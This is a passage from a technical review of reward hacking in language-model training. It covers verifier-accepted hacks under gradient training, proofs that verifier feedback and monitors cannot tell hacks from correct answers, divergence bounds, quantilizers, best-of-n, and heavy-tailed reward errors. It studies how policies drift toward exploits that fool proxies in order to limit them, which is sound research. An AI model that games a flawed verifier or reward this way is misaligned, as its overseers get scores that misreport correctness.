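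Gradient training does not preserve these proportions. In an example from the paper, each response has its own logit, a number that the model converts into a probability. The prompt has one correct response with probability 0.2, one hack with probability 0.6 and one rejected response with probability 0.2. The reward gradient for each logit is proportional to the response's probability, so the hack's logit rises three times as fast as the correct response's. The total probability of accepted responses rises at a rate of 0.0416 per unit of training time, but the correct response's probability falls at a rate of 0.0016, even though the verifier gives it full reward.

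Proposition 3.1 of the paper states when this happens. Under gradient flow, which is gradient ascent with exact gradients and infinitely small steps, a run contains a later policy with higher verifier reward and lower correctness than an earlier one if and only if at some moment

p · (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of change of p)

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted responses shift toward hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more responses. In the example they are 0.0120 and 0.0104. Correctness can still improve while the hacked share rises, if acceptance rises fast enough.

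Proposition 3.2 explains what drives the hacked share. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients, with respect to the model's weights, of the log-probabilities of producing a correct, hacked or rejected response. The hacked share grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

Moya and colleagues call q ‖s_H − s_G‖² the hack bias. Hacks contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so training favors them more as they become more common. The other term, correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive when the change that favors correct responses over rejected ones also favors hacks over correct responses. Suppose correct programs tend to be longer than rejected ones, and programs that only fool the tests are longer still. A model that learns to write longer programs will then pass more tests, and hacks will increase the most.

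Negative leakage pushes the hacked share down. With a separate logit for each of the three responses, leakage is −1 and hack bias is 2q, so the hacked share grows only if hacks already make up more than half of accepted responses.

The researchers tested this in a simulation with eight prompts, an initial acceptance rate of two-thirds and an initial leakage of −1. Hack bias started at 4q. When hacks initially made up 10 percent of accepted responses, correctness rose throughout. At 30 percent it rose and then fell, and at 50 percent it fell from the start. They then kept the initial share at 30 percent and changed only the features of the rejected responses. With leakage at −3, correctness rose throughout, while with leakage at +1 it began to fall after a brief rise. A verifier's error rate is therefore not enough to predict whether training on that verifier will do harm.

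### Why verifier feedback cannot settle the matter

Proposition 4.3 proves that no training method relying only on verifier feedback can guarantee that it will make hacks less likely without affecting correct answers.

The proof uses two worlds. The verifier accepts the same responses in both, but the accepted responses that are correct in one world are hacks in the other. Training starts from the same policy, samples the same responses and receives the same rewards, so the training record is identical. A controller that uses only this record therefore makes the same update in both worlds. If that update makes hacks rarer in one world, it makes correct answers rarer in the other, so the controller can't meet the requirement of fewer hacks and no loss of correct answers in both worlds.

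A monitor raises the alarm equally often in a world with hacks and in an alternative world where every accepted response is correct (Proposition 4.1). Even with the information that hacks exist, a monitor cannot guarantee better accuracy than a coin toss when it labels a particular accepted response (Proposition 4.2).

KL penalties fall under the same limit because they depend only on the current policy and the reference, neither of which contains the missing information about which accepted answers are right. A penalty does restrict how far the policy can move. Moya and colleagues show that under gradient flow from the reference, KL never exceeds (1 − p₀)/β, where p₀ is the initial acceptance rate. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of a hack then changes by at most √((1 − p₀)/(2β)). This bound is weak at ordinary settings. With p₀ = 0.5 and β = 1, it allows a change of 0.5, and reducing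 that to 0.05 requires β = 100.

The pull toward the reference can help or hurt, depending on how good the reference is. In the example with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the penalty has no gradient at the reference, so the probability of the correct response falls at first for any β. As the policy moves away, the penalty pulls the ratio of correct answers to hacks back to one to three. With β = 1, the probability of the correct response settles at 0.23, above its initial 0.2.

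In the paper's own case, by contrast, the pull toward the reference can make errors more common. The verifier accepts both a correct response and a wrong one, so there is no reward gradient and only the pull toward the reference remains. If the current policy favors the correct response more strongly than the reference does, that pull makes the wrong response more likely. For example, a policy that is right 90 percent of the time would drift back toward a reference that is right half the time. The paper works this out for a penalty on the ratio of the two probabilities, and a KL penalty pulls in the same direction.

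### Adding information about correctness

Moya and colleagues propose getting the missing information from audits, which check whether particular accepted responses are correct. Their method estimates the weight change that would most quickly make audited hacks rarer, then removes the part that would alter verifier reward. The resulting correction doesn't change how fast total acceptance grows, so any probability it takes from hacks must go to correct responses.

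The proof that this works assumes that audits cover all the hacks the policy produces and that the correction is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's push toward them. The experiments suggest that partial coverage can be enough. The researchers trained a half-billion-parameter model to replace digits in a sequence, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that ended correctly but was otherwise wrong, so copying it was a hack. They had first trained the model on a mixture of 30 percent correct responses, 30 percent hacks and 40 percent rejected responses.

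After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct. With the correction, correctness reached 97.2 percent when the researchers audited every accepted response and 95.2 percent when they audited a quarter of them. The task is artificial, and exact labels are easy to get. If an expert needed an hour to produce each correct label, auditing even a quarter of accepted responses would take a lot of time.

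### How far the impossibility result reaches

Proposition 4.3 is a worst-case result. A method must succeed for every way of dividing accepted responses into correct ones and hacks, including divisions that nobody familiar with the task would believe. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that a method may work on a particular task, and that knowledge of the task can rule out the divisions their proof relies on.

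One way to do that is to assume a minimum correlation between verifier reward and correctness. Suppose the verifier accepts 80 percent of the reference's responses and 95 percent of those are correct. The correlation is then about 0.89. In the world where correct answers and hacks trade places, it is only about 0.10. A designer who has good reason to believe that the correlation is above 0.5 can rule out that world. The reason must come from outside the verifier, such as a sample of answers that experts have checked. The assumption also does not rule out subtler swaps among rare responses, which barely affect the correlation.

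The impossibility result also uses a demanding standard, that hacks must become rarer at every moment. The ideal KL-penalized path doesn't meet it, because hacks and correct answers become more common together, but correctness never falls along that path under the paper's assumptions. Laidlaw and colleagues use a less demanding standard, doing no worse than the reference, and a known correlation between the two rewards is enough to limit the possible loss.

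## How much true reward can be lost within a given distance

If the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is known, it's possible to bound how much true reward a nearby policy can lose. Several other assumptions also give bounds, each for a particular measure of distance.

Write e(y) = proxy(y) − true(y) for the proxy's error on a response y. When training moves the policy from π₀ to π, the true reward changes by

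true gain = proxy gain − hidden loss, where hidden loss = E_π[e] − E_π₀[e]

A proxy error that is the same on every response cancels out when the policy is compared with the reference. The designer can measure the proxy gain, so any upper limit on the hidden loss sets a lower limit on the change in true reward.

### Four guarantees and what they assume

The simplest assumption is that the error always lies in an interval of width B. Moving an amount TV of probability between responses can then raise the average error by at most B · TV, so by Pinsker's inequality the hidden loss is at most B√(KL/2). Wahi (2026) derives this limit, which does not guarantee any improvement, in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* and points out that it controls only the disagreement added since the reference.

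Errors can also be unbounded but rarely large. An error is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if, for every t > 0,

E_π₀[ exp( t(e − ē) ) ] ≤ exp( t²σ²/2 )

where ē is the average error under the reference. Roughly, large errors must be no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The derivation of the KL penalty's ideal policy showed that E_π[f] − KL(π‖π₀) never exceeds log E_π₀[exp(f)], for any function f of the response. Setting f = t(e − ē) gives

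t · hidden loss ≤ KL + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t and setting t = √(2KL)/σ shows that the hidden loss is at most σ√(2KL). An error of width B is always sub-Gaussian with σ = B/2, so the first limit follows as a special case. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that optimizing a normally distributed reward raises it by exactly σ√(2KL). A policy that happened to optimize a normally distributed error would therefore reach this limit.

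If the designer knows only that the error has a standard deviation σ under the reference, chi-squared divergence still gives a limit. Write the hidden loss as

Σ π₀(y) · ( π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 ) · ( e(y) − ē )

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most √χ² · σ, where √χ² is the root mean square of the first bracket and σ is that of the second.

The fourth guarantee applies to any measure of harm that is never negative. Under a likelihood-ratio cap of M, each response is at most M times as probable as it was under the reference, so the policy's average harm is at most M times the reference's. Applying this bound doesn't require knowing which responses are harmful or how bad the worst one is.

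The last column of this table shows each limit applied to the three-response example at β = 1, where the proxy gain is 0.266 and the hidden loss is 0.086.

| Assumption about the error | Distance | Limit | Hidden loss at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies in an interval of width B | KL | B√(KL/2) | at most 0.77 |
| Sub-Gaussian with parameter σ | KL | σ√(2KL) | at most 0.50 |
| Standard deviation σ | Chi-squared | σ√χ² | at most 0.16 |
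| Never negative | Ratio cap M | average error at most M times the reference's | at most 0.086 |

In the example, the error is 3 on the exploit and 0 on the other responses, so B is 3. The error's standard deviation is only 0.30 because the exploit is rare, but its sub-Gaussian parameter is about 0.98. The two KL limits exceed the proxy gain, so they cannot rule out a fall in true reward. The chi-squared limit guarantees a true gain of at least 0.107. The ratio limit is exact because the exploit is the only source of error and the response whose probability grew most.

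A tighter KL limit would not fix the first two guarantees. For small KL, the largest possible proxy gain is about 0.52√(2KL) and the bounds on the hidden loss are 1.5√(2KL) and 0.98√(2KL), so all three shrink at the same rate as the limit tightens.

These limits also cannot be used to rank two policies by risk. Wahi gives an example with three outputs that are equally likely under the reference, where the proxy overrates the second by 1. Changing the probabilities to 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 moves the policy 0.28 nats from the reference but makes the overrated output less likely. Changing them to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27 moves it only 0.013 nats but makes the overrated output more likely.

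### When a KL limit stops protecting

Suppose an exploit has probability q under the reference. The cheapest way to raise it to p is to shrink every other response by the same factor, which costs

KL = p log( p/q ) + (1 − p) log( (1 − p)/(1 − q) )

The table shows how common the exploit can become under different limits.

| Limit | Exploit starts at 1 in 100 | Exploit starts at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
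| KL of 0.1 nats | 8% | 1.2% |
| KL of 1 nat | 36% | 9.5% |
| KL of 4.6 nats | 100% | 38% |
| Chi-squared of 1 | 11% | 0.1% |
| Ratio cap of 10 | 10% | 0.001% |

If the reference policy produces an exploit with probability q, a KL limit of log(1/q) nats or more allows a policy that always produces it. For an exploit with a probability of 1 in 100, that threshold is 4.6 nats. Because KL depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio, making this exploit ten thousand times rarer lowers its maximum probability under a 1-nat limit only from 36 percent to 9.5 percent. If rare responses can also have extreme rewards, a small KL limit may not restrain the proxy reward at all, as the next section explains.

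The first guarantee in the earlier table fails even sooner. Total variation never exceeds 1, so B√(KL/2) says nothing once KL reaches 2 nats.

A KL penalty gives a weaker guarantee than a hard limit because it doesn't fix the distance in advance. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective scores at least as high on that objective as the reference does, so β · KL can't exceed the proxy gain. If proxy rewards lie between 0 and 1, this guarantees only that KL ≤ 1/β. For β above one-half, the square-root limit on the gain tightens this to KL ≤ 1/(2β²). Monteiro Paes and colleagues give an exact formula for the proxy gain, which equals β times the sum of KL(π‖π₀) and KL(π₀‖π).

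With β = 0.1, the penalty permits a KL of up to 10 nats. If an exploit has a reference probability of 0.01, any β below about 0.22 permits a policy that always uses it. Nearly that outcome occurs when the proxy gives the exploit 1 and everything else 0. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy then multiplies the exploit's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which raises its probability from 1 percent to 99.6 percent.

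Monteiro Paes and colleagues also compare training on the proxy with training on the true reward at the same β. The two resulting policies differ in true reward by at most a constant times the product of the proxy's root-mean-square error under the reference and the true reward's standard deviation. In the worst case, the constant is exp(2m/β)/β, where m is the largest absolute reward. With m = 2 and β = 0.25, as in the example, the constant is about 36 million.

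### Quantilizers and best-of-n sampling

Likelihood-ratio caps have a longer history in AI safety than in language-model training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) presents quantilizers, a proposal by its researcher Jessica Taylor. They are meant to avoid problems like a system that tries to make money on the stock market even if that causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the reference's actions by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q of the probability, and samples from what remains. With q = 0.1, it acts as the reference does in the best 10% of cases, as measured by proxy reward.

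A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference, so its expected hidden harm is at most 1/q times the reference's. If the reference causes a crash once in a million trades, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in ten thousand trades. Every action the quantilizer keeps becomes 1/q times as likely, so its KL divergence from the reference is log(1/q).

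A quantilizer is also the best policy for a designer who knows only the reference's average cost. An adversary could put all of that cost on the action with the largest ratio of policy probability to reference probability, so the worst case depends only on that ratio. For a given cap on the ratio, a quantilizer earns the highest proxy reward because it gives the best-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows. *when to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes this as the original setting, in which the part of the true reward missing from the proxy is never positive.

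That assumption matters because a ratio cap limits how much more often a policy does something harmful, but lets it stop doing something useful altogether. If the reference brings hidden benefits as well as hidden costs, they may cancel in its average, which then gives no protection. The post argues that a demonstrator's hidden costs should be low because teachers may forget to penalize some failures, but shouldn't overlook mistakes they often make themselves.

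*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes quantilizers as appealing because the designer need not trust any individual action, just as a random apple from a large heap is probably fine even if one apple is rotten. It also raises the question of how anyone would estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable risk. To be 95 percent confident that the reference causes a disaster less than once in a million actions, someone would have to observe about three million actions without one.

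Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. It can return a response only if that response is among the n draws, which happens with probability at most n · π₀(y). The ratio is therefore at most n, and so is the factor by which any non-negative cost can grow. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, cite the limit

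KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

which is about 0.81 nats for n = 5 and 3.6 nats for n = 100.

A softer version of best-of-n picks among the n candidates at random, favoring those with higher scores. If rewards lie between 0 and R and a candidate's weight is exp(k · proxy), the KL is at most log( n / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−kR)) ). With n = 100 and kR = 1, this bound is about 0.98 nats. In an experiment with a one-billion-parameter model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n when a weak reward model chose the responses, and softening the choice reduced the decline.

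Aminian and colleagues also bound how far best-of-n can fall short of the best possible policy. As n grows, the bound approaches the proxy's largest error times (1/√p₁ + 1/√p₂), where p₁ is the reference probability of the response with the highest proxy reward and p₂ is that of the response with the highest true reward. The theorem requires both rewards to be non-negative, so in the three-response example we add 1 to the true reward. The largest error is then 2 and the bound is about 23, which is uninformative because true rewards differ by at most 2.

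The ratio cap gives a much tighter guarantee. In the example, best-of-n produces the exploit with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is at most n percent. True reward peaks at 0.87 when n = 5 and is below the reference's 0.48 once n reaches 30.

The next table compares four policies with a proxy reward of about 1.02. The chi-squared policy is the one that reaches this score with the smallest chi-squared divergence.

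| Policy | Exploit | True reward | KL | Chi-squared | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 0.49 | 12.2% | 0.65 | 0.50 | 1.75 | 12.2 |
| Smallest chi-squared | 3.8% | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 3.8 |
| Best of 5 | 4.9% | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 4.9 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 2.0% | 0.96 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 2.0 |

The KL-penalized policy is closest to the reference in KL but has by far the lowest true reward. It keeps KL low by multiplying the probability of one rare response by a much larger factor than the other policies do. Ranking these policies by KL alone, with the closest first, would put them in the reverse order of their true reward.

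This advantage depends on the errors being rare. Wahi works out an example with five outputs in which a proxy gives 0.90 to a worthless output that the reference already produces half the time. A ratio cap of 2 lets a policy produce only that output, as a quantilizer with q = 0.5 does. Even best-of-2 lowers true reward from 0.31 to 0.18. KL penalties also fail on this proxy, since true reward falls as soon as the policy moves away from the reference.

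### A guarantee from correlation

The chi-squared guarantee needs the standard deviation of the proxy's error, which depends on the units of both rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues use the correlation r instead. Their Theorem 5.1 applies to any policy that never does anything the reference never does. If r is positive under the reference, then

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain / σ_proxy − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) ]

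where σ_true and σ_proxy are the two rewards' standard deviations under the reference. In tasks with many steps, χ² compares occupancy measures.

The proof rescales the true reward and the proxy to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference, giving T and P respectively. The difference P − rT has variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². Its average can therefore rise by at most √((1 − r²)χ²) when the policy moves, by the finite-variance guarantee. Rearranging this bound gives the theorem.

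In the example, r is about 0.835, and both standard deviations are about 0.52. The theorem gives these results along the KL-penalized path:

| β | Chi-squared | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.266 | 0.136 | 0.180 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 0.500 | 0.163 | 0.179 |
| 0.25 | 26.7 | 1.004 | −0.569 | −0.534 |

At β = 1 and β = 0.5, a designer who knew the correlation could be certain that training had helped, without measuring the true reward of the trained policy. At β = 0.25, the proxy gain is the largest in the table, but the lower bound on the change in true reward is negative.

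The theorem also suggests training a policy to maximize the proxy reward minus σ_proxy√(1 − r²) · √χ². The reference has a guaranteed gain of zero, so a policy that maximizes the guarantee can't have a lower true reward than the reference. In the example, this policy gives the good response 94.3 percent of the time and the exploit 5.7 percent. Its guaranteed gain is 0.289 and its actual gain is 0.407, for a true reward of 0.89, compared with at most 0.69 with any KL penalty.

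The factor 1/r does not favor a poorly correlated proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the right side of the theorem is at most (1 − √(1 − r²))/r times √χ². That multiplier is about 0.54 at the example's correlation and falls to roughly r/2 when the correlation is weak.

For every correlation r between 0 and 1, there are tasks in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a positive guaranteed gain, and other tasks in which maximizing the guaranteed gain leads to the policy with the highest true reward. From the correlation alone, we can therefore conclude that the method's ideal result will do no harm, but not whether the method will find an improvement.

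Estimating r is the harder problem in practice. In the example, if a designer's sample contains no exploit, the estimated correlation is 1 and the recommended penalty is zero. The policy that maximizes the objective then always produces the exploit. A designer can guard against this by using a low estimate of r, but needs a reason to believe the true value isn't even lower.

### Why a smaller neighborhood keeps the same trade-off

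An elementary derivation shows what the correlation does close to the reference. Consider the ball of policies with √χ² ≤ ρ, and write each policy as

π(y) = π₀(y) · ( 1 + h(y) )

Under the reference, h has mean zero and standard deviation √χ², which is at most ρ. The gain in any reward is that reward's covariance with h under the reference.

By Cauchy-Schwarz, the proxy gain is at most ρσ_proxy. A policy reaches this maximum when h = ρP, with P again the standardized proxy. This is a valid policy as long as no probability becomes negative, which in the example requires ρ to be below about 1.02. The true gain of this proxy-optimal policy is the covariance of ρP with the true reward:

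true gain of the proxy optimizer = r · ρσ_true

Now consider policies in the same ball that leave the proxy reward unchanged, so that any loss of true reward is invisible to the proxy. For these, h has zero covariance with P, and only the part of the true reward that the proxy doesn't track matters. This part has standard deviation σ_true√(1 − r²), so

worst hidden loss at unchanged proxy reward = √(1 − r²) · ρσ_true

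whenever the ball is small enough for the policy that reaches this value to be valid. Both quantities are proportional to ρ. Halving the radius halves the worst hidden loss, but it also halves what the designer can gain from training. The ratio between them is √(1 − r²)/r at any radius. It is about 0.66 in the example, exactly 1 at a correlation of 0.71, and 1.73 at a correlation of 0.5.

With ρ = 0.1 in the example, the proxy-optimal policy gains 0.043 in true reward. The worst hidden move shifts about 0.019 of probability away from the good response, half to the plain response and half to the exploit. The proxy scores for those two are 0 and 2, which average to the good response's score of 1, so the policy's proxy reward doesn't change, but its true reward falls by 0.029. With ρ = 0.01, the gain is 0.0043 and the loss is 0.0029.

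This fits with the 2022 theorem, which guarantees a harmful trade-off in every neighborhood. A policy that fully optimizes the proxy in a small chi-squared ball still improves the true reward whenever r is positive. Splitting h into a part along P and a remainder shows that a policy at distance ρ that only partly optimizes the proxy must also improve the true reward if its proxy gain exceeds √(1 − r²)ρσ_proxy. Theorem 5.1 gives a positive guarantee under the same condition.

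In the example, the required share is 55 percent. The KL-penalized policy achieves 96 percent of ρσ_proxy at its own distance when β = 1, 76 percent when β = 0.5, and 37 percent when β = 0.25. At the weakest penalty, most of the movement is therefore in directions that contribute little proxy reward relative to the chi-squared distance they add.

Improving the ratio of loss to gain requires a better proxy, such as the average of several reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if the errors of n models are independent and average to zero, the gap in true reward between a policy trained on their average and one trained on the true reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Averaging does not remove a mistake that all the models share.

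### Chi-squared preference optimization

When the proxy comes from human comparisons, some of its error is due to limited data. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) shows that a chi-squared penalty can control this part of the error. The method starts from n pairs of responses sampled from the reference, each labeled with the response people preferred. The labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the odds of preferring one response over another are the exponential of the difference in their rewards.

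Chi-squared divergence matters because the data come from the reference. If a reward model has a root-mean-square error of ε on the reference's responses, its average error on another policy's responses is at most ε√C, where

C = E_π[ π(y)/π₀(y) ] = 1 + χ²

is the policy's coverage coefficient. A policy with a high C often gives responses for which the training data contain few examples. (Huang and colleagues include a factor of ½ in their chi-squared divergence, so in their notation C is one plus twice the divergence.)

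The method changes one line of direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues built on the KL penalty's formula. It replaces the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y) with the ratio plus its logarithm, which corresponds to penalizing both chi-squared and KL divergence. The chi-squared penalty protects against reward hacking. The derivation also requires every probability to stay above zero, and the KL penalty ensures this, because a chi-squared penalty alone can give low-scoring responses zero probability.

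The combined penalty limits extreme probability ratios much more tightly than a KL penalty alone. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R, and let z be a response's probability under the best policy for the combined penalty, divided by its probability under the reference. Then β(z + log z) equals the response's reward plus a constant. The ratios average to 1 under the reference, so the smallest is at most 1. The largest therefore satisfies z + log z ≤ 1 + R/β, so no ratio exceeds 1 + R/β. Under a KL penalty alone, the limit is exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are 11 for the combined penalty and about 22,000 for KL alone. An exploit with a reference probability of 0.01 can reach a probability of at most 11 percent under the combined penalty.

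Theorem 3.1 turns this into a guarantee about true reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, and with β tuned to the comparison policy π′, the trained policy's true reward falls short of that of π′ by at most a constant times

V · e^(2R) · √( C′ · log(N/δ) / n )

Here C′ is the coverage coefficient of π′, N is the number of policies the method can choose from, and V is an upper bound on the differences between the rewards those policies imply. Those policies must include the best one for the true reward under the combined penalty.

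The shortfall depends on the coverage of the comparison policy, not on that of the worst policy training might reach. In the three-response example, the coverage coefficient is about 2 for always giving the good response and 100 for always giving the exploit. The method needs data in proportion to the comparison policy's coefficient, which is about 2 if that policy always gives the good response. Huang and colleagues say that the guarantees for ordinary direct preference optimization depend on the worst coverage, which would be 100 here. They also give an example in which no choice of β lets the ordinary method match theirs. The reference has a coverage coefficient of 1, so with enough data the trained policy can't be much worse than the reference.

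β is hard to tune because its ideal value depends on the coverage of a good policy that nobody has found yet. A default value works for all comparison policies at once, but it puts C′² instead of C′ under the square root. The factor e^(2R) can also be large. Huang and colleagues attribute it to the Bradley-Terry model, under which people almost always choose the better of two responses that differ greatly in quality, so the size of the difference is hard to estimate from their choices.

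The theorem treats the reward behind people's choices as the true reward. More comparisons reduce random error in estimating that reward, but if people consistently prefer a flattering answer to a correct one, the method will learn that preference more accurately.

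## Rare extreme rewards and the failure of KL limits

The KL guarantees in the previous section assume that large proxy errors are impossible or very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) drops this assumption and shows that if extreme rewards are not rare enough under the reference, a policy can reach any average proxy reward, however high, within any KL limit above zero.

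### Heavy and light tails

Kwa and colleagues call a distribution of rewards heavy-tailed if, for every s > 0,

e^(st) · Pr(reward > t) → ∞ as t → ∞

A reward distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Power laws and lognormal distributions have heavy tails, while normal and exponential distributions have light ones.

A language model with a maximum response length has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards have a maximum and can't be heavy-tailed. But the theorems are still relevant if rewards follow a heavy-tailed curve up to very large values.

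### A large gain at a tiny divergence

Suppose every reward under the reference policy is at least 1, and a reward exceeds t with probability 1/t² for any t ≥ 1. The average reward is then 2. Rewards above 10,000 occur about once in 100 million responses and average 20,000.

A new policy makes those responses 100,000 times as likely, so that they occur once in 1,000, and scales down all other responses slightly. This adds about 0.001 × 20,000 = 20 to the average reward. The cost is

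KL = 0.001 · log(100,000) + 0.999 · log(0.999) ≈ 0.0105 nats

If the rewards followed an exponential distribution with the same average of 2, raising the average by 20 would take at least 7.6 nats.

In the heavy-tailed case, raising the threshold reduces the required KL divergence even further. Rewards above one million average two million, so the policy has to produce them only once in 100,000 responses to raise its average reward by the same 20, at a KL divergence of 0.00015 nats.

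Theorem 1 of the paper generalizes this. If a policy raises the probability of a reward above t to c/t, for some constant c, its average reward rises by at least about c, and its KL is at most about (c/t) · log(1/Pr(reward > t)). Under a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the KL goes to zero as t increases. This holds however large the gain c is.

Theorem 3 extends the result to language models, where the policy chooses tokens and the reward depends only on the finished text. The proof constructs a new policy by multiplying the reference policy's probability of every response with a reward above t by the same factor. The KL between the two policies over whole responses then equals the KL between their reward distributions, and the response probabilities determine the token probabilities.

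### What happens to the true reward

By Theorem 2, if a quantity such as reward is light-tailed under the reference, a KL limit also limits how far its average can rise, and this maximum rise shrinks to zero as the KL does.

If the true reward is light-tailed but the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, some policies have a KL close to zero and an enormous proxy reward, but a true reward no better than the reference's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

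*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimizing the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. Despite its name, catastrophic Goodhart is the weak kind. But Theorem 1 also applies to harm. If each response with a proxy reward above 10,000 in the example also did at least 10,000 units of harm, true reward could fall by a large amount at the same KL divergence of 0.0105 nats.

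### Chi-squared limits need finite variance

In the example, the chi-squared divergence is about 0.001² / 0.00000001 = 100, so a modest chi-squared limit would rule this policy out. Whether such limits work in general depends on how heavy the tail is. For three different tails, the table shows how far the policy must diverge from the reference to raise the average reward by 20 if it makes only rewards above a threshold more likely.

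| Chance of a reward above t | KL, threshold 10,000 | Chi-squared, threshold 10,000 | KL, threshold 1 million | Chi-squared, threshold 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ | 0.027 | 1.8 million | 0.00039 | 180 million |
| 1/t² | 0.0105 | 100 | 0.00015 | 100 |
| 1/t^1.5 | 0.0037 | 0.44 | 0.00005 | 0.044 |

A KL limit fails in all three cases. For the 1/t³ tail, rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.87, so by the earlier chi-squared bound, no policy can gain 20 with a chi-squared below about 530. The 1/t^1.5 tail has infinite variance, so the bound gives no limit, and the chi-squared needed for the same gain falls toward zero as the threshold rises.

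The 1/t² tail also has infinite variance, but it is the borderline case. A policy can get its chi-squared below 100 by spreading the extra probability over rewards of many sizes, though getting it down to 1 would take rewards of around 10⁸⁸.

A cap on the likelihood ratio between the policy and the reference limits the policy's average reward as long as the reference's average reward is finite. With a cap of 10, the highest possible average reward for the 1/t² tail is 6.3, which a quantilizer with q = 0.1 reaches.

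*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a related guarantee for Rényi divergences, which at order 2 equal log(1 + χ²). For any order above 1, limiting the divergence keeps the proxy gain finite when the chance of a reward above t falls roughly like exp(−t^θ). This covers heavy tails with θ below 1, but not power laws.

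### When the error is light-tailed and independent

Theorem 4 covers the favorable case, where the proxy is the sum of the true reward and an independent error, both light-tailed, and the true reward has no maximum. In this case, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

The penalty's formula explains why. It multiplies each response's probability by

exp( (true + error)/β ) = exp( true/β ) · exp( error/β )

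If the two are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of true reward. The policy gets the same true reward as one trained on the true reward itself at the same β. Suppose both are normal, with standard deviations of 1 for the true reward and 2 for the error. The true reward then rises by 1/β, and the error only adds to the KL, which is 2.5/β² instead of 0.5/β². (The theorem also needs an optimal policy to exist. With exponential tails, the penalized objective has no maximum once β is small enough.)

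The result of selecting responses by proxy reward depends on tails in a similar way. Theorems 5 and 6 apply to keeping only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold. If the independent error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true reward, the average true reward returns to the reference policy's average, because a very high proxy reward is most likely due to a very large error. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and the true reward has no maximum, the average true reward grows without limit.

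*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes best-of-n sampling when the true reward has a maximum. As n grows, the true reward approaches that maximum if the errors are normal, but returns to the reference's average if they follow a power law. With Laplace errors, whose exponential tails are between those two in heaviness, the true reward levels off. For example, if half of all answers are correct, correct answers score 1 point higher, and the Laplace error has a scale of 1, accuracy never exceeds 73 percent however many samples we draw.

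### When the error depends on quality

Theorems 1 to 3 don't assume independence, but the favorable result does, and Kwa and colleagues say that practice seems to violate it. Light tails alone are not enough. Suppose that responses with true reward v have normal errors with mean zero and variance σ²(v). Averaging over the errors, the KL penalty's formula multiplies the probability of those responses by a factor proportional to

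exp( v/β + σ²(v)/(2β²) )

As β falls, the second term dominates, so the policy moves toward responses whose scores vary most, whatever their quality. Suppose good responses have a true reward of 1 and an error with standard deviation 1, while bad ones have a true reward of 0 and an error with standard deviation 2. The odds of a good response then fall below their reference value once β drops below 1.5. At β = 0.5, they are about 1/55 of that value.

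Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward follows a standard normal distribution and only responses with true reward between −1 and 1 have any error. Very high scores then come almost entirely from responses in that range. They give the limit of the true reward as 0, but it should be 1, because better responses within the range still reach a high score more often. Their conclusion that the true reward stops growing still holds.

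Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, report that dependence between the goal and the error does not change the nature of the effect when both are light-tailed. These examples show that this can't hold for average true reward in general.

The same pattern appears in real reward models. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. In 71 percent of cases, wrong answers had a lower average score than correct ones but a larger variance. The best of n normal draws grows roughly like the mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations, so the best wrong answer eventually overtakes the best correct one, at about

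n = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. On grade-school math, one reward model gave correct answers a mean of −2.8 and a standard deviation of 0.70, and wrong answers −4.0 and 1.18. For a single problem with those figures, the crossover comes at about 22 samples.

### Measurements of reward models

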